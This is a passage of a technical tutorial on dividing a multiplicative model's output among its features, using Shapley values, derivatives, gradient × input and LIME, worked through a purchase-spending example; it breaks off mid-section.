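# Dividing a Model's Output Among Features That Multiply: Additive Approximations and Shapley Values

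## Why a product has no obvious division among its factors

Feature attribution explains one output of a model by dividing it among the model's inputs. A model here is any function that takes several inputs and returns a number, such as a spreadsheet formula, a regression, or a neural network. Each input that receives a share is a *feature*. Shares must be measured relative to something, so whoever explains the output chooses a *baseline*, the value or values that stand in for a feature treated as absent. The quantity to divide is the output at the actual values minus the output at the baseline. If the shares add up to exactly that difference, the attribution has the property of *completeness*, which game theorists call efficiency.

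A sum is easy to divide among its terms. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives the example of a company whose divisions operate independently. Total profit is the sum of the divisions' profits plus some constant, and each division's share is the profit it made. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives a lemma for models of the form $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, where feature $i$ moves from $r_i$ to $s_i$. If the shares satisfy completeness, a feature the function ignores receives nothing, and the shares for a sum of functions are the sums of the shares for each function, then the only possible share for feature $i$ is $f_i(s_i) - f_i(r_i)$.

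Many models are *multiplicative*, meaning that their output is a product of terms that each depend on one feature, or a weighted sum of such products. The number that a feature contributes to a product is its *factor*. A log-link regression for insurance costs adds terms on the logarithmic scale, so its predicted cost is a base cost multiplied by one factor for the driver's age, another for the region, and so on. A Cox survival model multiplies a shared risk over time by one factor per patient characteristic. Logical AND is also a product, with factors that are each 0 or 1. A factor can equal the feature's value, as a price might, or differ from it. For example, the feature "age 19" might contribute a factor of 1.8.

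### The rectangle and its corner

Take the simplest product, $x_1 x_2$, and let the features move from the baseline $(r_1, r_2)$ to the actual values $(s_1, s_2)$. A product of two positive numbers is the area of a rectangle, so the output grows from a small rectangle to a large one, and the added area falls into three pieces:

$$s_1 s_2 - r_1 r_2 = (s_1 - r_1)\,r_2 + r_1\,(s_2 - r_2) + (s_1 - r_1)(s_2 - r_2).$$

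Suppose a firm used to buy 4 units of a good at a price of 1 and now buys 5 units at a price of 12. Its spending rises from 4 to 60, so the difference to divide is 56.

```
price
 12  +-----------------------+------------+
     |  price strip          |  corner    |
     |  4 × 11 = 44          |  1 × 11    |
     |                       |  = 11      |
  1  +-----------------------+------------+
     |  baseline             |  amount    |
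     |  4 × 1 = 4            |  strip     |
     |                       |  1 × 1 = 1 |
  0  +-----------------------+------------+
     0                       4            5   amount
```

The strip on the right is the extra unit at the old price. It belongs to the amount, because it would be there even if the price had not changed. Likewise, the strip on top belongs to the price. The corner is the extra unit multiplied by the extra price. It belongs to neither feature alone, because it disappears if either one returns to its baseline. This is an *interaction*, the part of the output difference that arises only when two or more features change together. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, arrive at the same three pieces from statistics, where the strips are "main effects" and the corner is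 the interaction effect.

Everyone who divides a product agrees about the strips, at least once the baseline is fixed. The dispute is over the corner.

It need not be small. Here it is 11 out of 56, about a fifth. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, measured the joint part in a simplified climate model with 14 influences on temperature, such as carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions, taking as output the accumulated warming above 2°C by 2100. Switched on one at a time, the influences accounted for 108.85 degree-years; all together they produced 141.30. So 23% of the response came from combinations. (That model is no simple product, but any nonlinear model can have such a joint part.)

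The drawing shows the case where both features rise, but the algebra also holds when either one falls, with decreases counted as negative. If the amount goes from 4 to 5 while the price falls from 12 to 10, the strips are 12 and −8 and the corner is −2, so spending rises by 2.

### Dropping the corner, sharing it, or listing it

One response is to replace the product with a sum, called an *additive approximation*, and take each feature's share from its term in the sum. The terms usually come from derivatives. At the baseline, one more unit adds 1 to the total and raising the price by 1 adds 4, so the amount gets 1 × 1 = 1 and the price gets 4 × 11 = 44. These shares are the two strips without the corner, and they add up to 45, which is 11 too low. With derivatives at the actual values, the amount gets 12 × 1 = 12 and the price gets 5 × 11 = 55. Both shares now include the whole corner, so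 their sum, 67, is 11 too high. Fumagalli and colleagues use two terms for these outcomes, which also apply to methods without derivatives. A *pure effect* is the effect of changing a feature while all the others stay at the baseline, and a *full effect* is the effect of changing it when all the others already have their actual values. LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input, is also an additive approximation, but how it treats the corner depends on the points used in the fit.

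Shapley values share the corner out, so that the total comes to 56. How they do it takes a few definitions, which follow below.

One can also report the corner as a separate item, as investment analysts have long done. A portfolio's return is the sum of each asset class's weight times its return, and the standard comparison with a benchmark has a term for the weights, a term for the returns and a leftover term for both at once. Sun and Sundararajan write that completeness requires the leftover term but that it yields no insight. That seems a little harsh, since an analyst who wants to know how strongly two features depend on each other needs that number. But a firm that wants to set a bonus for the people who negotiate prices needs one figure for the price's contribution, and a separate corner does not supply it. Jansma calls the first task *decomposition*, which lists every joint term, and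 the second *attribution*, which gives one number to each feature. A decomposition gets long quickly, since $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, go further and do not divide credit among features that interact. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with all baseline values 0 and all actual values 1, Shapley values give each feature 1. Sivill and Flach find this misleading, because changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ from its actual value moves the output twice as much as the same change to $x_1$. Their method gives 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$ and $x_3$ jointly. If the model is a single product, though, all the features form one group, which receives the entire difference. In the purchase example, the method would assign 56 to amount and price jointly, which is safe but adds nothing to what the firm already knew.

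### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to measure a player's prospects in a game where players can cooperate. For attribution, the features are the players. A *coalition* is a set of features held at their actual values while the rest stay at the baseline, and the worth of a coalition $S$, written $v(S)$, is the model's output with the features set this way. The purchase example has four coalitions: neither feature (4), the amount alone (5), the price alone (48) and both (60). The *marginal contribution* of a feature is the change in output when it is added to a given coalition. For the amount, this is 5 − 4 = 1 when it is added to the empty coalition and 60 − 48 = 12 when it is added to the price, and the difference of 11 is the corner again.

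So the amount has two marginal contributions, and we have seen no reason to prefer either. The *Shapley value* averages them. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) imagines players joining a queue in random order, with all orders equally likely, and defines a player's value as its expected marginal contribution on arrival. Two features can arrive in only two orders, so this expectation is the average of the two marginal contributions.

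| Order of joining | Amount adds | Price adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount, then price | 5 − 4 = 1 | 60 − 5 = 55 | 56 |
| price, then amount | 60 − 48 = 12 | 48 − 4 = 44 | 56 |
| average | 6.5 | 49.5 | 56 |

The feature added last is credited with the corner. Each feature is last half of the time, so on average it gets its own strip plus half the corner, which is 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 for one feature and 44 + 5.5 = 49.5 for the other. Every row adds up to 56, so completeness holds automatically.

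For $d$ features, with $D$ the set of all of them, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all $d!$ feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the members of $S$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to order the features after $i$.

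An average over orders may look arbitrary. The main argument for it is that it is the only rule with four properties, which authors call axioms:

- The shares add up to the output minus the baseline output (efficiency, or completeness).
- Two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same share (symmetry).
- A feature that never changes the output gets nothing (dummy, or null player).
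- If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two (additivity, or linearity).

Shapley had three axioms, because his version folds the first and third into one, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* shows.

The axioms determine how to divide the rectangle. The game is the sum of three smaller games, one for each piece. The first is worth 1 to any coalition that contains the amount. The price is a dummy in that game, so the amount gets the 1. By the same reasoning, the price gets all 44 of the second game. The third is worth 11 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The two features are interchangeable there, so by symmetry each gets 5.5. By additivity, the amount gets 6.5 in total and the price gets 49.5. Jansma recounts the classical proof that this works for any number of features. Each joint part is split equally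 among the features that produce it, because each of them is equally likely to arrive last in a random order.

The price and the amount each get 5.5, half of the corner, because the corner exists only when both increase. Without the extra unit, there is no corner at any price. People tend to object to this equal split because the price went up twelvefold and the amount by a quarter. Shapley's own illustration has one player with a left glove and another with a right glove, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove for nothing. Each player's value is 50 cents. That game is a logical AND, so its picture would have no strips and the corner would be the whole dollar.

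### Two meanings of "additive"

The additivity axiom concerns the sum of two *games*, though it is easy to misread as a claim about the model. Suppose the firm buys from two suppliers and its total bill is $a_1p_1 + a_2p_2$. The axiom allows us to divide each supplier's bill separately and then add up the shares. It does not imply that $a_1p_1$ is, or resembles, a sum of something due to $a_1$ and something due to $p_1$. Sun and Sundararajan describe the axiom as a kind of procedural invariance, because bookkeeping by sub-process gives the same result as bookkeeping for the whole. An *additive model* is one without corners, like the company with independent divisions, but the axiom applies to any model, however multiplicative.

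For additive models, the different ways of dividing the output agree. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) work out the linear case with independent features. A feature's Shapley value is then its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what most people would have chosen anyway. They doubt that the additivity axiom is well justified for other models. They argue that adding two games together has no very clear meaning, and they cite a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy.

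Without the additivity axiom, one could split the total equally among all features that have any effect and still satisfy the other three axioms. In the purchase example that means 28 each, which ignores the strips. But Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, found another way to exclude such rules. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry and never lowers a player's share when its marginal contributions all stay the same or rise. The equal split fails this last requirement. Adding a fee of 10 that depends on the price alone raises the amount's share from 28 to 33, although its marginal contributions are still 1 and 12. So someone who distrusts additivity can drop it and still get 6.5 and 49.5, provided they accept that a feature's share should depend only on its own marginal contributions.

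### A purchase with three factors

The numbers above come from an example of Sun and Sundararajan with one feature removed. In the original, the supplier is foreign, and spending is the product of three features: the amount $a$, the price $p$ in the foreign currency and the exchange rate $c$. The manufacturing department determines the amount, the procurement department negotiates the price, and nobody in the firm controls the exchange rate, so the firm has a practical reason to want the three shares. It makes a good running example because every figure is small enough to check by hand:

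$$f(a, p, c) = a \cdot p \cdot c, \qquad \text{baseline } (4, 1, 1), \qquad \text{actual values } (5, 12, 1.5).$$

Spending rises from 4 to 90, leaving a difference of 86 to divide. With three features, the rectangle becomes a box. Three of the added pieces each belong to one feature, three exist only because a particular pair of features changed, and the small block in the far corner exists only because all three changed. There are now four shared pieces to divide instead of one, and the features can change in six orders instead of two.

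## Choosing the factors and the baseline

The 86 in the running example is this quarter's spending minus last quarter's. Someone who asked why the firm spends 90 rather than nothing would have 90 to divide, and would get different shares from the same formula. Before applying any method, an analyst therefore has to decide what stands in for an absent feature and which numbers count as features. Either decision can change every share in a product, whereas in a sum it affects only the terms it concerns. In a product, the choice of features can also reverse a share's sign.

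### Zero, one or a reference case

The table gives the Shapley shares for three baselines, rounded to two decimals. Each share is a factor's contribution averaged over the six orders in which the factors can join. A later section shows the calculation.

| Baseline (a, p, c) | Baseline output | Difference | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
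| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 89 | 34.33 | 43.08 | 11.58 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 4 | 86 | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 |

With a baseline of zero, every coalition has a value of zero until the third feature joins, because a product with a zero in it is zero. The whole 90 is then joint, and each feature gets 30. The shares would still be 30 each if the firm had bought 500 units at a price of 0.12. They show only that the firm needed an amount, a price and an exchange rate to spend anything at all, which was already obvious. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, call zero the default in many implementations but often pathological, since a zero can have a meaning of its own, such as black for a pixel.

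The second row replaces each absent factor with one, which leaves the product unchanged. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) call this value the *neutral factor* in *QuadraSHAP*. The shares then divide the increase from 1 to 90 among the three factors. The exchange rate gets a small share because its value, 1.5, is close to one. This baseline suits models whose factors are ratios to some reference. In an insurance tariff, for example, a factor of 1 might belong to the standard region, so "absent" would mean "in the standard region".

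In some models, a neutral factor of one may not correspond to any possible input. For example, some predictors compare the input with each training example one feature at a time, multiply these similarities together, and take a weighted sum of the products over all the examples. For every factor to equal one, the input would typically have to match all the training examples at once. The shares still add up to the output minus the sum of the weights, but there may be no input whose output is the sum of the weights.

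A baseline of one also depends on the units. Suppose the firm records the price in hundredths, so that the formula becomes a·p·c/100 and the price is 1,200. A baseline of 1 now means a price of one hundredth, and the price's share rises from 43.08 to 46.96 although the purchase is the same. Sun and Sundararajan make it an axiom that neither the units nor the zero point of a variable should affect the shares, and the methods they study satisfy it provided the baseline is converted along with the actual values. Last quarter's price is 1 in the old units and 100 in the new, so the third row of the table doesn't change. A baseline of zero stays the same when the units change, but not when the zero point does. A temperature of 0, for example, is freezing point in Celsius and much colder in Fahrenheit.

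The third row uses a *reference case*, here the preceding quarter, to explain why spending rose from 4 to 90. This is the relevant row for deciding on a bonus in the procurement department.

The second and third rows differ only in the baseline for the amount, yet the price's share rises by 19.25 between them. In a product, an absent factor still multiplies the others by its baseline value. For example, raising the price from 1 to 12 costs more if the firm was already buying 4 units than if it was buying 1. In an additive model, a feature's share depends only on its own two values, so another feature's baseline would not affect it. When features multiply, the baseline therefore needs some thought even for a feature of no interest.

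### Averaging over background data

Often there is no obvious reference case. A lender who explains one applicant's credit score may want to compare it with all past applicants. The worth of a coalition is then an average: hold the coalition's features at their actual values, fill in the others from each row of the background data, and average the outputs. For $n$ rows $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, this is

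$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\; x^{(b)}_{D \setminus S}\bigr).$$

This is the *interventional* value function, also called marginal, because it sets the coalition's features regardless of which values usually accompany them. Because Shapley values are additive, each feature's share is the average of the shares it would get with each background row as the reference case. The shares add up to the output minus the average background output.

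For a product of independent features, the whole data set reduces to one row. Suppose the firm's records contain amounts of 2 and 6 and prices of 0.5 and 1.5, all four combinations are equally common, and the exchange rate was always 1. Average spending is (1 + 3 + 3 + 9)/4 = 4, which is also the mean amount times the mean price, 4 × 1. The same works for every coalition, since the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means:

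$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_{j \notin S} u_j(X_j)\Bigr] = \prod_{j \notin S} \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_j(X_j)\bigr],$$

where $u_j(X_j)$ is the factor that feature $j$ contributes. Averaging over these records is thus the same as using the baseline (4, 1, 1), and the shares are again 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08. For a weighted sum of products, the argument applies to each product separately.

One has to average the factors and not the features. If half of an insurer's customers are 19 with a factor of 1.8 and half are 45 with a factor of 1.0, the mean factor is 1.4. The factor for the mean age, 32, could well be 1.05. (If every factor has a mean of zero, the average brings back the equal split of the zero baseline, an objection for a later section.)

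The shortcut fails when features are correlated. Suppose the firm always bought 6 units when the price was 0.5 and 2 units when it was 1.5. The means are still 4 and 1, but spending was 3 every time, so the average output is 3 and the difference to divide is 87. Computed from the actual rows, the shares are 9.17 for the amount, 62.92 for the price and 14.92 for the exchange rate. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the discrepancy comes from multiplying averages instead of averaging products. It is small here, but there is little reason to accept it unless there are too many rows to process.

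### Interventional or conditional

Whole rows preserve the correlation among the absent features, but not between absent and present ones. For example, one of the correlated past quarters has 6 units at a price of 0.5 and spending of 3. If we explain it against the same records, the output and the average are both 3, so the shares must add up to 0. The interventional worth is 6 × 1 = 6 with only the amount present, and 0.5 × 4 = 2 with only the price present. The amount gets 2, the price gets −2 and the exchange rate gets 0.

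The *conditional* value function averages only over cases that agree with the coalition's values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The firm spent 3 whenever it bought 6 units, and also whenever the price was 0.5. Every coalition is worth 3, so every share is 0.

The interventional shares measure how the inputs affect the formula's output. Here, the large amount raised spending and the low price lowered it. The conditional shares measure how much we learn about the output from knowing an input, and in these records neither input gives any information about spending. The two value functions agree if all the features are independent of one another.

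The main complaint against the interventional form is that it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur, such as 6 units at a price of 1.5. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a modeller who adds a feature $x_3 = x_1x_2$ to the data. Filling in $x_3$ from another row almost always breaks this equation, so the explanation depends on the model's outputs for inputs unlike any in the training data. They also recount an attack in which researchers built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so that the explanation looks fair.

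Conditional shares have their own problems. An exact calculation needs a separate distribution for each of the $2^d$ coalitions, which usually means building a second model of how the features are related. Conditional shares can also credit a feature that the model ignores, if that feature helps to predict one that the model uses. Kumar and colleagues report disagreement over whether this is a fault. Someone looking for a proxy, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race, would want to see that credit, while others find it paradoxical. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also finds that conditional shares are highly sensitive to sparse data. In the running example, the records contain no purchase of 5 units, so there is nothing to average over.

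*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice "not a settled matter" and notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to the interventional form. *InstaSHAP* (2025) repeats the criticism that interventional and single-baseline shares overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data. For a spending formula, though, the algebra is what we want to explain, and the formula is as valid for 6 units at 1.5 as for any other purchase. The criticism is stronger for a model fitted to data, because its outputs far from the data are guesses.

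### Credit for an output of zero

Shares measured against an average can surprise people, as logical AND shows. Suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is their product. The average output is 0.25. If we know that one feature is 1, the expected output is 0.5, and if we know that it is 0, the output is 0.

| Input | Output | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Total |
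|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |

The documentation of SHAP, a software package for Shapley explanations, works out the first two rows and leaves the third as an exercise. In that row, if $x_1$ joins first, the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.25. If it joins second, the output is already 0 and stays there, so the contribution is 0. The average is 0.125. For $x_2$, the two contributions are −0.25 and −0.5, which average −0.375.

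So the feature that is present earns positive credit for an output of 0. Imagine a lender who approves a loan only if the applicant has enough income and no past default. An applicant with enough income and a default is refused, and the explanation gives income a share of 0.125. That share is correct if the question is why the output is 0 rather than the average of 0.25, because the income did improve the odds. But no applicant receives an output of 0.25. Kumar and colleagues make the general point that an average used for comparison may be an outcome that no possible case has. If the applicant wants to know why the answer was no rather than yes, the baseline should be an approved case, (1, 1). Income then gets 0 and the default gets −1.

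### What counts as one factor

The shares also depend on how the features are listed. When both baseline values are zero, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get half of the output $x_1x_2$. Suppose $x_2$ is itself a product $u \cdot v$, and someone lists $u$ and $v$ separately. The function is the same, but it now has three indispensable features, and each gets a third. Splitting $x_2$ has reduced the share of $x_1$ from one half to one third.

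*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) treats this as a fraud problem. If two data providers are worth something only together, each earns half. If one of them splits its data between two names, and both parts are needed, that provider collects two thirds.

Merging features has a smaller effect with a realistic baseline. The firm could treat the price in local currency, p·c, as one feature that rises from 1 to 18. With last quarter as the baseline, this raises the amount's share from 8.58 to 9.5. The difference comes entirely from the joint block of all three features, which equals 1 × 11 × 0.5 = 5.5. The amount gets a third of this block before merging and half after. With the zero baseline, the whole output is in that block, so merging raises the amount's share from 30 to 45.

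The firm should treat price and exchange rate as separate factors, because the procurement department negotiates the price but has no influence on the exchange rate. A manager who only sees prices in local currency has no reason to separate them.

Duplicates have the opposite effect. Kumar and colleagues consider a data set with features $A$ and $B$ and add a third, $C$, that always equals $B$. Under the conditional value function, $B$ and $C$ are equally informative and must get equal shares. If $\Delta(A, \emptyset)$ is what $A$ adds on its own and $\Delta(A, B)$ what it adds once $B$ is known, the share of $A$ changes from

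$$\tfrac12\,\Delta(A,\emptyset) + \tfrac12\,\Delta(A,B) \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac13\,\Delta(A,\emptyset) + \tfrac23\,\Delta(A,B),$$

because $A$ now comes after at least one of the two copies in two thirds of the orders. In the AND example at (1, 1), this raises $A$ from 0.375 to 0.417. $B$ falls from 0.375 to 0.167, and $B$ and $C$ together have 0.333, less than $B$ had alone. Splitting a feature into parts that are both needed raises their total, whereas adding a copy lowers it, since either copy will do.

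Kumar and colleagues point out that two auditors can therefore obtain different figures for the same model just by listing different features, if $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly. One proposed remedy is to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. $C$ then gets no share if it is merely a consequence of $B$, but the auditor has to know which feature causes the other. Interventional shares avoid the problem when the model does not use $C$, because $C$ is then a dummy.

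Values within a single feature can also be merged. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports an experiment that reduced race to two groups, one category and all the others, and trained a classifier on the result. The average Shapley share of race fell in every grouping. When the groups were White and everyone else, it fell only slightly, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature. Retraining may explain part of these changes. But *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports from earlier work that steps such as binning a continuous feature can change the shares substantially even when the classifier stays the same.

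### Dividing an average that hides a mixture

The choice of factors can also decide whether a share is positive or negative. An advertiser's spending is the number of clicks times the cost per click. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who buys both search ads and cheaper ads on websites, which they call content ads:

| | Search: cost per click | Search: clicks | Content: cost per click | Content: clicks | Overall cost per click |
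|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 | $0.505 |
| Final | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 | $0.0396 |

The cost per click doubled in both channels, but the overall cost per click fell by more than 90% because nearly all the clicks now come from the cheap channel. Spending rose from $101 to $400, so there is $299 to divide.

If the two features are total clicks and overall cost per click, the Shapley shares are about $2,696 for clicks and −$2,397 for cost. An advertiser would conclude that lower prices had saved money. Dividing each channel separately and adding the results gives $150.50 to cost per click ($100 from search and $50.50 from content) and $148.50 to clicks. Sun and Sundararajan consider the second answer more meaningful, which seems right, since no price fell in either channel. The overall cost per click is an average weighted by each channel's proportion of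 clicks, so a shift in clicks between channels looks like a change in price. Both answers satisfy completeness, so checking for it would not reveal the problem.

The rule is to attribute each term separately, then add up the attributions. By additivity, this works whenever the total is a sum of products, such as the combined bill from two suppliers. If only aggregate figures are available, the advertiser can at least call the second feature "price and mix".

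### Fixing and recording both choices

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Three of the items cover the features and their grouping, the baseline, and the value function. They count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if the researcher conceals the choice of baseline or presents the result as the only possible one.

1. Write the question as "why this output rather than that one?", and compute the second output. If it is a value that nobody would have expected, or that no case can have, choose another baseline.
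2. List the features at the level at which someone can act on them or wants to judge them. Look for totals and averages that mix several products, and divide those products separately. Look also for duplicates and for features computed from other features.
3. Record the baseline value of every feature, with its units. For background data, record which rows they are and how many, whether the value function is interventional or conditional, and whether the calculation used the rows themselves or only the mean factors.
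4. Repeat the calculation with one other defensible baseline and one other grouping, and report any change in sign or ranking. If the software estimates the shares by random sampling, first run it twice on identical settings, because a smaller difference than the one between those two runs is no evidence of anything.

For the purchase, the question is why the firm spent 90 this quarter when it spent 4 last quarter. The features are the number of units, the price in foreign currency and the exchange rate. The baseline is a single reference case, (4, 1, 1).

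## Approximating the product by a sum

An additive approximation is the quickest way to get three shares of the 86. Derivatives give one with almost no computation, and the widely used program LIME fits one to the model's outputs. For a plain product, both methods amount to taking derivatives at some point between the baseline and the actual values, and most of the difference between their results comes from the choice of point.

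### Derivatives at either end

Spending is a·p·c, so its derivative with respect to the amount is p·c. At this quarter's values that is 12 × 1.5 = 18, the cost of one more unit. To get a share, multiply each derivative by the change in its feature:

| Derivatives taken at | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the actual values | 18 × 1 = 18 | 7.5 × 11 = 82.5 | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 130.5 |
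| the baseline | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 11 = 44 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 47 |

Neither total is close to 86. Sun and Sundararajan compute the first row to show what goes wrong when the changes are large. They add that no systematic way of choosing a single point would suit their purposes.

In a plain product, a derivative is exact even over a step as large as 1 to 12, where it would normally be a rough guide, because the output is linear in each factor when the others are held fixed. If the price returns to 1 and nothing else changes, spending falls from 90 to 5 × 1 × 1.5 = 7.5, a drop of 82.5. The first row therefore contains the full effects and the second row the pure effects. Each of the six numbers is correct for one factor on its own, but adding them up is a mistake. Undoing the change in amount saves 18 and undoing the change in price saves 82.5, which add up to 100.5, but undoing both saves only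 84.

The gap comes from the shared blocks of the box in the three-factor example, which are 11 for amount and price, 22 for price and exchange rate, 0.5 for amount and exchange rate, and 5.5 for all three. The baseline total leaves out all four, so it is 39 too low. The other total counts each pair's block twice and the triple block three times, so it is 33.5 + 2 × 5.5 = 44.5 too high.

Scaling the first row down proportionally until it adds up to 86 assigns 54.37 to the price. Scaling the second row up in the same way assigns it 80.51. Both rows then have the right total, but we have no more reason to believe either of them than before.

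Multiplying the derivative by the change is also exact only if the output is linear in the feature itself. If the firm instead quotes its exchange rate as foreign currency per unit of local currency, the rate falls from 1 to 0.667, and spending is a·p divided by the rate. The derivative at the actual values is −135, and multiplying it by the change of −0.333 gives a share of 45, but restoring the old rate still saves 30. An analyst who can run the model should therefore restore the baseline value and subtract the resulting output from the actual output, which gives 30 under either convention.

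### Gradient × input

Another common method, *gradient × input*, multiplies the derivative by the feature's value instead of its change. On a plain product, this assigns the whole output to every factor, because the derivative is the product of the other factors, and multiplying it by the factor itself gives the full product. Here 18 × 5, 7.5 × 12 and 60 × 1.5 all equal 90, so the shares add up to 270. With d factors, they would add up to d times the output.

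This is the first row of the table again with a baseline of zero, where every full effect is the entire 90. As with the zero baseline for Shapley values, you can't tell the sizes of the individual factors from the shares. The equal shares are correct in one sense, because a 1% rise in any one factor raises spending by 1%, or 0.90.

Dividing each 90 by three gives 30 and corrects the total. Dividing by a single number works only if every term of the model has the same number of factors. For $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with all features equal to 1, gradient × input gives 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5, but the output is 3. The method counts each term once per factor, so we have to divide each term's contributions by its number of factors before adding across terms.

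### How LIME fits a sum

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no derivatives and no access to the formula, only the ability to run the model. The procedure, in the form that people use for images and text, goes like this:

1. Perturb the input. Create many variants, each of which keeps a random selection of features at their actual values and resets the rest to the baseline. Run the model on all of them.
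2. Weight the variants by closeness to the input. A variant counts for less the more features it has at the baseline, and the *kernel width* σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
3. Fit a linear surrogate. Choose an intercept and one coefficient per feature so as to make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. (The software adds a small penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero.)
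4. Read the coefficients as the features' shares.

Three features give only eight variants, so we can do the fit by hand. A very wide kernel weights all eight equally, and the best surrogate then starts at −5.75 and adds 8.125 if the amount is at its actual value, 61.875 if the price is, and 14.625 if the exchange rate is.

| At actual values | Spending | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | −5.75 | 9.75 |
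| amount | 5 | 2.375 | 2.625 |
| price | 48 | 56.125 | −8.125 |
| exchange rate | 6 | 8.875 | −2.875 |
| amount, price | 60 | 64.25 | −4.25 |
| amount, exchange rate | 7.5 | 17 | −9.5 |
| price, exchange rate | 72 | 70.75 | 1.25 |
| all three | 90 | 78.875 | 11.125 |

The coefficients add up to 84.625, which is much closer to 86 than either set of derivatives. However, the surrogate's largest error is on the purchase it is meant to explain, and it predicts negative spending for last quarter.

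### The coefficient for a product

There is a formula for these coefficients. Suppose each feature is at its actual value with presence probability q, independently of the others. Because the features switch on and off independently, the best coefficient for feature i is simply the average output with the feature on, minus the average output with it off. Switching it on changes its factor from $r_i$ to $s_i$. Every other factor equals $s_j$ with probability q and $r_j$ otherwise, so its mean is $(1-q)r_j + q s_j$, and independence lets us multiply the means:

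$$\beta_i = (s_i - r_i)\prod_{j \neq i}\bigl[(1-q)\,r_j + q\,s_j\bigr].$$

At q = 1/2 the means are 4.5, 6.5 and 1.25. The amount gets 1 × 6.5 × 1.25 = 8.125, the price gets 11 × 4.5 × 1.25 = 61.875, and the exchange rate gets 0.5 × 4.5 × 6.5 = 14.625.

These are also the derivatives at the point halfway between the two quarters, times the changes. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) give the general result in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. Any game has a smooth extension that fills in the values between its coalitions. When players join independently, the coefficients of the best linear fit are the derivatives of that extension at the point whose coordinates are the players' probabilities of joining. For spending, the extension is the formula a·p·c evaluated at values between those of the two quarters. So q = 0 gives the derivatives at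 the baseline, q = 1 gives those at the actual values, and a q in between gives those at a point on the straight line joining the two. The coefficients for q = 1/2 are called the Banzhaf index, which game theorists first used to measure voting power.

The formula also shows why 84.625 is so close to the correct total. A block that k features share contributes $kq^{k-1}$ times its size to the total. At q = 1/2, each pair block counts once and the triple block counts three quarters of once, so the total is short by a quarter of 5.5. In the two-factor purchase, the fit at q = 1/2 would reproduce the Shapley values of 6.5 and 49.5. With more factors, the total can be much less accurate. If the output is a logical AND of ten features, all switched from 0 to 1, each coefficient is 1/512 and the total is about 0.02, although the output changes by 1.

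One could also solve for the q that makes the total come out right. Here it is about 0.516, and the shares are 8.41, 62.51 and 15.09. Unfortunately the right q depends on the numbers, so a second supplier would need another one, and the shares for the combined bill would no longer be the sums of the shares for each bill. (Averaging over all values of q avoids the problem, and turns out to give the Shapley values.)

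### What the kernel width does

LIME has no setting called q, but its kernel width is one in disguise. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, analyse the version in which a variant with m features at the baseline gets the weight $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$. That weight is a product of one $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ for each absent feature. Drawing variants evenly and then weighting them is therefore equivalent to switching on each feature independently with probability

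$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

A very wide kernel gives q = 1/2, and narrowing it moves q towards 1. For the purchase, ignoring the penalty, the shares are:

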